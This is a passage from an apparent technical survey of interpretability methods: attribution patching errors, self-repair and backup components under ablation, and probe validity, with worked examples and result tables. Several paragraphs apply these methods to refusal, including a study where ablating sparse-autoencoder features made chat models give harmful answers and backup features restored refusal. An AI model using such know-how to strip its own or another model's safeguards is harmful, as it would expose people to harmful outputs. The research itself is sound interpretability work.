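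Kramár and colleagues tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and focused on components that attribution patching misses because it scores them too low. Researchers can rule out components that score too high by running activation patching on the top candidates, but this check doesn't reach the ones that were missed. Kramár and colleagues traced the misses to saturated attention and to effects that cancel out.

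Saturation occurs in the softmax, the function that turns a head's match scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the first position's match score is 5 higher than the second's, which gives the first a weight of 0.993. In the contrast run the difference is −1 and the weight is 0.269. The true change is −0.72, but a straight-line estimate from the first run predicts only −0.04, because the curve is almost flat at 5, with a slope of 0.0066. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched input to the softmax and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less compute than two forward passes, and it removed most of the large misses among attention components in Pythia-12B on a prompt about cities and countries.

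Cancellation arises because a component can affect the output both directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.1, and an important component looks negligible. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

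GradDrop corrected three large misses among the MLP neurons. For two of these neurons, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, and GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts.

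These fixes can still miss important components. To estimate how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the unchecked components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that do not. The difference gives an upper confidence bound on that component's effect.

### Curvature in later layers

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to curvature, the Hessian term ½ δᵀ*H*δ in the Taylor expansion. For MLP neurons, the curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore arises in how later layers respond to the patch.

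Computing *H* in full would be impractical, since an activation with 4,000 numbers has 16 million second derivatives. Zhang and Wang need only the product *H*δ. They run one backward pass to get the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and run a second backward pass on the resulting number. This gives *H*δ, which they multiply by δ to get the correction.

Zhang and Wang's appendix describes computing the corrections for all heads in one shared second pass. Algebraically, sharing the pass adds terms for interactions between one head's change and the others', which don't arise when a researcher patches a single head. Zhang and Wang compare the corrected scores with real patching, so their error figures should already include any error these terms add.

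A single correction can also overshoot. Take the metric 1 − *e*⁻ʰ and move *h* from 0 to 3. The true change is 0.95. The slope at 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates 3. The second-order term is −4.5, which makes the corrected estimate −1.5, with the wrong sign and a larger error than before. The multi-step version takes a new slope and a new curvature at the start of each of its *K* steps:

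estimate = Σ [ ∇*M*(*hₖ*) · δ/*K* + δᵀ*H*(*hₖ*)δ / (2*K*²) ].

With three steps the estimate in the example is 0.75, and with five it is 0.88. Each step costs two backward passes.

### Errors by model and task

Zhang and Wang tested the method on three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In factual recall, it completes a statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The contrast prompts swap a name in IOI and replace one token with a random token in the other two tasks. The metric is the log-probability of the correct next token.

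Their main measure is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true patching effects, divided by the range of true effects, so zero is a perfect score. The estimates in the last column use the average slope at ten points while only one head's activation changes.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Average slope, 10 points |
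|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
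| | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| | GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Plain attribution patching has errors from 7% to 69%. The 7% figure is the least reliable, because Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the greater-than task depends on. The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. In every model, it was larger on factual recall than on IOI, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on the third.

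On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single second-order correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the activations change too much between the two prompts for one step to be accurate. Using five steps reduced the error to 18%. A single correction helped in every other case, though usually not by much on factual recall.

Some of the remaining error probably does not come from curvature. The average slope along one head's own path gives the exact patching effect, so the error in the last column should disappear as the number of points grows. But on IOI in Pythia-410M it was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Sharp bends between the sampled points could explain why the error did not shrink, and so could a difference in what the two procedures change in the model. In either case, more computation may not remove the error.

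The error depends as much on the type of component as on the task. Zhang and Wang also report the median error across all components of each type, relative to each component's own score. It was 4% to 7% for attention heads, but 42% to 45% for the residual stream in two models and 46% for whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For single neurons, it was 33% to 35% when they took the activation before the neuron's activation function and 4% to 6% when they took it after. Patching a neuron has the same effect at either point, so researchers can avoid most of this error by using the later value, as Kramár and colleagues did.

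On factual recall in Pythia-410M, the median error across heads was 4%, while the five most important heads had an average error of 69% of the range. The two percentages have different denominators, but the gap suggests that attribution patching is least accurate for the heads researchers most want to find.

Arora and colleagues found a similar difference between component types on a benchmark of simple tasks that includes IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Rankings from weaker gradient methods differed from the team's learned ranking mainly for MLP blocks, and hardly at all for attention heads. Activation patching mostly agreed with the learned ranking for both component types.

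### Screening, flagging and fixing

Zhang and Wang propose scoring every component with attribution patching and correcting only the doubtful scores. They identify these with a reliability score, for which they recommend a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

Zhang and Wang tested how well a threshold of 0.3 detects estimates that are off by more than half, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The threshold flagged 40% of all components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were that far off (its recall), but only 36% of the components it flagged had such an error (its precision). Out of 1,000 components, a researcher would correct about 400, of which 144 needed it, and would miss about 18 others that did. Detection was much better for components with larger activation changes or larger true effects. The AUROC was above 0.97 in each of the top three quarters on either measure, compared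 with 0.70 overall.

The amount of compute the procedure saves also varies. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, using 28% of the compute. In a different sample from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components, and correcting those lowered the median error by only 10%. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, a one-step correction of every head took 2 to 29 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang estimate that averaging the slope at ten points for each head separately would take about 25 GPU-days.

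Correcting an attribution patching estimate can change which heads a researcher keeps. On IOI, patching head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small has an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would leave it out. The head's reliability score is 1.32, far above the threshold. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still well below the true effect, and the rank to 12th. With the correction, the top 20 heads are the same as those from activation patching. Without it, 19 of the 20 match.

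### Agreement depends on the statistic

Zhang and Wang also compared complete rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For attribution patching, τ ranged from 0.35 on IOI in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. A τ of 0.35 means that about two thirds of pairs of heads are in the right order. The one-step correction changed τ by at most 0.015, so almost all of its benefit comes from the few heads near the cutoff.

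Gemma-2-2B had the highest τ of all on factual recall, but there attribution patching found only 47% of the true top five heads. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, τ was lower at 0.57, but it found 88% of them. This is partly because τ compares scores averaged over prompts, while the percentages must come from comparing top-five lists prompt by prompt, since a single pair of lists could only give a multiple of 20%. Averaging lets errors on individual prompts offset one another, so a method that is reliable for a task overall can still be wrong about individual prompts.

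Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in these comparisons, shows the opposite result. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) had it complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B, after three solved examples. They took the average output of each of the 5,120 heads on intact prompts, patched it into prompts with a scrambled pattern, and compared the results with those of attribution patching on the same trials.

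| Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.983 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.60 |
| Overlap of top 20 | 95% |
| Overlap of top 50 | 90% |
| Overlap of top 150 | 91% |

The two lists of 150 heads share about 136 heads, whereas two random lists of that length would share about four. The Spearman correlation is lower, probably because thousands of heads have effects so close to zero that small errors can reorder them. Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is a good way to select the most important heads in this model, but that the two methods' complete rankings are not interchangeable.

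They then used attribution patching on 16 other models and checked the rankings by deleting heads from the top down. Averaged over all 17 models, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than removing the same number at random. This is good evidence that the top-ranked heads include some that the task depends on. But they did not match the random sets to the selected heads by layer, so some of the difference may come from which layers the heads were in.

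The same procedure can also produce close agreement in one model and almost none in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instruction, for example by replacing a noun with a synonym, reversing a direction, or deleting the text, and patched the attention output at selected layers of the part that generates movements. For GR00T N1.7, the two methods' results had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972. For π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero.

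Attribution patching made its worst errors in π0.5 by getting the direction of the effect wrong. At four layers it estimated an effect near zero or slightly positive, while activation patching gave a strongly negative one. These layers explain only part of the failure, since excluding them raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.25 and left the Pearson correlation at 0.10.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the layers that follow a patch, or that reversed directions push the model past a threshold. The metric, the squared error of the predicted movement, may also contribute, because its slope is zero where the prediction is exactly right. π0.5 reacted less than GR00T to changed instructions overall, so its predictions may have stayed closer to that point. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

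### Learning the errors, or changing the gradient

A few exact measurements could correct many attribution patching estimates if the errors are consistent. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, base a method on three regularities in the errors, which they illustrate on GPT-2. A few components account for most of the total error, the errors on any one prompt tend to be in the same direction, and each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task.

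Their method patches a small set of components exactly on each prompt. For every other component *i* it uses

*gᵢ* + *cᵢ*,

where *gᵢ* is the attribution patching estimate and *cᵢ* is a correction that they learn from exact measurements on earlier prompts or on the same one. They choose both the set and the corrections to minimize the average absolute error. Suppose a head's true effect exceeded its estimate by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on three earlier prompts. The single number that minimizes the average absolute error is the median, 0.6, so an estimate of 0.3 on a new prompt would become 0.9. Unlike the Hessian correction, this approach does not require the metric to curve smoothly. It does require errors to recur, which is more likely among prompts built from one template than among prompts that vary in topic and wording.

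The relevance patching (RelP) of Jafari and colleagues changes the backward pass instead. Zhang and Wang say it gives more faithful results in circuit discovery, but they left it out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity. In a benchmark by Arora and colleagues, another method based on relevance propagation was among those whose rankings agreed with activation patching on MLP blocks, where plain gradients did poorly. This indirect evidence makes RelP a reasonable choice for MLP components, but its rules still treat attention weights as constants, so it would miss the kind of saturated-attention effect that Kramár and colleagues recompute exactly.

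These methods all try to approximate activation patching, which has its own limits. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect activation patching assigns to a single component includes hidden interactions with other components. Even an error-free approximation would include those interactions.

### What may carry over to refusal, honesty and preference

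Researchers also use attribution patching to choose refusal and sycophancy heads, and the same causes of error should carry over to that work because they come from the structure of transformers, not from any particular task. Softmax saturates in a chat model as it does in Pythia, and direct and indirect effects can cancel for any metric. For the same reason, the advice to measure neurons after their activation function and to patch the top candidates before drawing conclusions still applies.

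Attribution patching had an error of 20% on one task and 53% on another in the same Llama model, and the correlation was 0.95 in one robot model and 0.09 in another. Because the results vary this much, an error rate measured on IOI is a poor guide to the error rate on refusal.

Errors may also be larger on refusal, because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart often differ in several words, whereas most of Zhang and Wang's contrast prompts differ from the original by one token or one name. If that doubles the change in activation, the first-order estimate doubles but the Hessian term quadruples, so the relative error roughly doubles. Zhang and Wang also tested a more natural contrast, replacing one landmark with another, and the one-step correction still cut the average error by 54% in GPT-2 Small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

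Using a logit difference instead of a log-probability is unlikely to solve the problem. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, measured before the activation function, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 39% with a logit difference and 41% with a log-probability.

For attention heads, researchers can often measure the agreement directly. Patching all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 20 pairs of harmful and harmless requests takes about 20,500 runs, which is feasible for a model of that size. They could then report the Pearson and Spearman correlations and the top-*k* overlap for refusal itself before applying attribution patching to a larger dataset. Patching each of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons on 20 pairs would take over 9 million runs, so researchers have to patch the highest-scoring neurons and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because checking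 only the highest-scoring neurons would miss those that attribution patching wrongly scored low.

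## Redundant components: when single ablations miss what matters

Even an exact ablation can show little or no effect for a component that produces the behavior in the intact model, because other components may compensate for its loss.

### How a backup hides a component

Suppose component A adds 2 to the metric. A later component B reads A's output and adds max(0, 1.5 − A), so it adds nothing while A is intact and a positive amount when A's output drops below 1.5. Component C always outputs 0.

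| Removed | A | B | C | Metric | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing A lowers the total by only 0.5, because B then contributes 1.5. Removing B changes nothing, because B contributes nothing while A is present. The two separate losses add up to 0.5, but removing both components lowers the total by 2.

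Gradients do not reveal B either. Gradient times activation gives A its full contribution of 2, but gives both B and C a score of 0. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove more generally that a silent backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect. No score that uses only these measurements of the intact model can tell them apart.

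GPT-2 Small behaves much like this on indirect object identification (IOI), a task that requires choosing the correct one of two names. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When Gong and colleagues ablated all three, the correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

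### Early work on self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. They measure it by comparing a component's direct effect on the correct token's logit with how much that logit changes when they ablate the component and the rest of the model responds. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect.

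If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In the examples they show, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and that earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models such backups.

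Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual heads on ordinary text, in several model families. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that some ablations raised the correct token's logit. They traced part of it to the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by a scaling factor *S* that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything that remains gets larger. In a simplified case where no later component responds,

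Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × Δdirect effect.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51, for a net change of −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough indication.

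Another part of self-repair comes from erasure, in which a later component cancels some of what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on IOI in GPT-2 Small to two heads that act this way.

### Backups and counterweights

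Erasure and backup both make a head's ablation effect smaller than its direct effect, but they have different implications for localization. With erasure, the small effect accurately measures the head's net contribution, because the later neuron was already canceling the rest. With backup, the head contributed the full amount in the intact model, and the ablation shows only that the model can compensate for the head's removal.

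Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair comes from components that were already working against the removed signal. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the normal value to the value on the matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than deleting the neurons. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise, while a component that was already opposing the signal should change in proportion to it.

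They found mostly proportional changes. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning their support for the answer grew as the original signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the intermediate steps fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's work, perhaps because deleting an activation shrinks the residual stream, while moving one may not.

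However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ among components in general. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' outputs was typically −0.15 to −0.3, where 0 would mean unrelated outputs. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

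Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured suppression and backup separately in six Pythia models. They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name on IOI, adjusting the ablation so each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation with the main backup heads frozen at their normal outputs, and again with the suppressing heads frozen too. All values are in logits, and a negative loss means the correct name's lead grew.

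| Model | Direct contribution removed | Actual loss | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, an ordinary ablation would suggest that the retrieval heads have no effect or are even slightly harmful. In Pythia-410M, most of the repair came from heads that normally reduce the correct name's lead and did so less after the ablation. These heads normally reduce the lead by about 1.1 logits in that model but by only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so they can contribute less repair in the larger model.

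In Pythia-12B, the loss was about two thirds of the removed contribution. This suggests that ablation may understate importance less in larger models, but the evidence comes from one templated task and one training run per model size. Backup components remain active in the largest model, where freezing them raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88.

### Gradient magnitude against single and joint ablation

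Single ablations can miss redundant components, so they are an imperfect standard for judging gradients. Ye used them this way in small transformers trained from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers, with four heads and one MLP block per layer, or 20 components in all. The models trained on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and had to generalize to lists of 8 to 11. Ye ranked the components twice, once by the size of their weight gradients and once by how much accuracy the model lost without each one, and repeated this for nine or ten training runs per task.

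| Measurement | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation, mean ablation | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Range over training runs, mean ablation | 0.59 to 0.82 | −0.18 to 0.64 |
| Average Spearman correlation, zero ablation | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy lost by removing two "Gradient Bloats" | 10.1 points | 25.4 points |
| Accuracy lost by removing two "Hidden Heroes" | 36.4 points | 13.9 points |

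"Gradient Bloats" are components that rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" are the reverse. Ye concludes that gradients overvalue the first group and undervalue the second. Results on the reversal task support this, since removing the Hidden Heroes did much more damage than removing the Gradient Bloats. On the sorting task, removing the Gradient Bloats did more damage on average, although the results varied widely between runs. Those components therefore mattered as a group, consistent with their high gradient scores, even though ablating them one at a time had wrongly made them look dispensable.

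Ye attributes this to redundancy. On sorting, ablating one Gradient Bloat head lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares it with the average single loss instead of the sum. By Ye's counts, each run had about 3.5 such heads. If the joint ablation removed all of them, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss was about four times that. Redundancy also varied between runs. In one run, the single loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, which is less than two single losses combined.

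Sampling noise may also have weakened the correlations. The baseline accuracies in the joint test are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 lists per measurement. With so few lists, an accuracy can easily shift by several points, so effects of around 3 points would be hard to rank regardless of the gradients.

*CascadeFormer* (Ahmad, Cao and Yun, 2026) offers a structural reason why gradients favor early layers. In a residual network, a layer's gradient sums the signals arriving through every later block, so early layers receive more of them. In Ye's sorting models, the average gradient in the second layer's heads was 3.3 times that in the last layer's. Comparing heads only within the same layer would remove this bias. Gradients can still carry useful information about importance despite the bias. In a 16-layer language model with about 1.2 billion parameters, each layer's share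 of the gradient during training correlated at 0.62 with the damage from removing that layer.

Adding up scores for individual heads can also predict the effect of joint ablation well. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols and measured how its preference between two answer words changed with the number of each symbol. They scored each head by its direct contribution to this change, without using gradients, then summed the scores over sets of heads. They tested 500 sets for each of four symbol orders. The Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the effect of intervening on the whole set was 0.84 to 0.92 for ablation and 0.76 to 0.88 for patching.

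These correlations are much higher than Ye's on sorting, but they do not show that self-repair was small. If the rest of the model always restored 70% of the loss, the correlation would be perfect, but every predicted loss would be more than three times the actual loss. A few strong heads can also produce a high correlation. For one symbol order, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect, so whether a set contained that head probably mattered more than anything else about it. When Li and colleagues tested small pools of heads in combination, 17% to 31% of the additions lowered a score that combines ablation and patching results, so the heads' effects did not simply add up.

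### What to put in a component's place

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu put every replacement on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value for a statement, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint between those values. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false statement, then for the true statement +1 is an activation of 3, 0 is 2, and −1 is 1.

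| Replacement | Activation | On the true statement | On the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch from the opposite statement | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement pushes it well past its normal value for a false one. On the false statement, setting it to zero doubles the neuron's signal instead of removing it. Averaging the results over both kinds of statement would therefore mix two opposite interventions. Mean ablation is close to neutral in this example, but it can also go wrong when the neuron's values on the two statements are close together, because a small distance between the mean and the midpoint is then large relative to the difference between those values.

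Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, usually chosen at random. This keeps the replacement realistic, but the result depends on which prompt is used. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts because individual replacements varied so much.

Rushing and Nanda compared resample, mean and zero ablation on one attention head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Resample ablation made the final normalization amplify the remaining signal on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. For another head in the last attention layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

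Ablation can push a model into states that no input could produce, so some researchers suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization factor. Patching in a component's value from a matched prompt is less likely to cause this problem, because the component has that value on a real input. The combination can still be unusual, since the rest of the model is processing a different prompt.

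Removing several components at once may take the model further from its normal states, so redundancy may not explain all the damage in Ye's joint ablations. A layer-matched random control would help separate the two causes. Ye compared zero and mean ablation only on single components, so their similar results do not settle the question for joint ablations.

A localization result is stronger if it holds for several kinds of replacement. Li and colleagues tried eight kinds on the heads they selected, and even the least effective removed 52% to 81% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols.

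### Finding backups, including in refusal

Even testing every pair of components takes a lot of compute, since the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs. Gong and colleagues instead start from a set of components already known to matter. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known set removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In the first example above, with A as the known set, B's effect grows from 0 to 1.5 while C's stays at 0. This method takes about two runs per head for each prompt.

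They tested how well several methods find the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

| Method | State of the model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with Kramár and colleagues' corrections | Intact | 0.665 |
| Single ablation | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Attribution patching with the corrections | Change between the two states | 0.938 |
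| Single ablation | Change between the two states | 0.941 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, and with that comparison, gradients work about as well as ablation. The result is also specific to the name movers. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, causing similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40.

The method is less convincing outside this well-studied case. Its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of head sets, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Researchers also need to know some of the important components before they can use it.

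Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found redundancy in refusal. They studied Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each harmful request, they searched for features whose ablation made the model comply. Some of the features they found were inactive on the requests where they seemed to matter. When the researchers left these features out of the ablation, the model stopped giving harmful answers to many of the requests that had previously produced them.

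Prakash and colleagues found that ablating features in early layers activated other features in later layers, which maintained the refusal. Because these backup features are inactive before the ablation, a search limited to features active on harmful requests would miss them, and gradient times activation would give them a score of zero. The study ablated learned features, so it doesn't show how common such backups are among heads or neurons. In Gemma, the ablations also produced harmful answers to only a minority of the requests.

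A head may contribute to refusal in the intact model even if ablating it alone leaves the refusal gap unchanged. To check, a researcher could remove the strongest known refusal components, repeat the single ablations, and look for heads whose effect has grown. They could then do the same after removing a layer-matched random set, to see whether the growth is specific to removing refusal components or follows from any damage of that size.

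## Probes: information a model holds but does not use

A single ablation can miss a component that helps produce a behavior. Probes tend to make the opposite error, because they can identify a component that carries information about the behavior but does not influence it.

### Why an accurate probe can mislead

Barez and colleagues describe two ways a probe can mislead, besides finding information that later layers ignore. It may respond to something that accompanies the property it is meant to detect, such as violent vocabulary in harmful requests. If it is flexible enough, it can also fit patterns in noise.

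Even a simple probe on a relevant activation can put weight on numbers that have no effect. Suppose an activation has two entries,

*h* = (*s* + *n*, *n*),

where *s* is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and *n* varies with the topic. Later layers read only the first entry. The best linear probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the topic and leaves exactly *s*. Half of the probe's weight is therefore on an entry that does nothing. The difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation is (2, 0), which lies entirely along the entry that matters. This holds only if both groups cover the same mix of topics. Otherwise *n* also differs between the groups, and the mean difference picks up topic as well.

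### Checks on a probe

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe succeeds through its own flexibility. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe that reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it may be memorizing. The random labels must stay consistent between training and test data, for example by giving each word one fixed label, because no probe could predict newly drawn random labels better than chance. Whole prompts rarely repeat, so a classifier that uses only the prompt's text is often a more useful baseline for refusal.

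*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used baselines of this kind on factual questions that small models often cannot answer. Some of the answers were refusals such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", which are different from refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe was 89.4% accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The best text-based classifier reached 82.0%, so the activations added 7.4 points. A probe predicting whether an answer would be correct reached 82.4%, but a classifier using the question's features and expected difficulty reached 80.0%. This 2.4-point difference is within the variation between test folds, so most of that probe's apparent success could come from the question alone.

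Amnesic probing tests whether the model uses the information, which neither baseline does. It ablates the direction of the probe's weights *w* and measures how the model's behavior changes. In the two-entry example, this turns (*s* + *n*, *n*) into (*s*/2 + *n*, *s*/2 + *n*). The probe's output is now zero for every request, but half of the signal remains in the entry that later layers read. Researchers often repeat the procedure by fitting a new probe to what is left and ablating its direction too. In this example, the second round leaves (0, 0), which removes the rest of the signal but also all the information about the topic.

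Barez and colleagues warn of leftover information and damage to other concepts. They also point out that unchanged behavior does not prove the information was unused, because models can encode information redundantly.

Activation patching can also be restricted to the probe's direction. With *h*₁ from a harmful request, *h*₂ from a harmless one, and *u* for the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the patched activation is

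*h*₂ + ((*h*₁ − *h*₂)·*u*)*u*.

The intervention changes only the value along the probe's direction, replacing it with one that occurs on a real prompt. If the model then refuses the harmless request, the information along that direction at that layer and position is enough to produce refusal.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an accurate probe affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and told it to answer incorrectly with "True" or "False". The probe was a direction at layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They measured the model's answers by the score of "True" minus the score of "False".

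They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to split the probe's output. If *fᵢ* is how active feature *i* is and *dᵢ* is the direction it adds to the activation, then

*w*·*h* ≈ Σ *fᵢ* (*w*·*dᵢ*).

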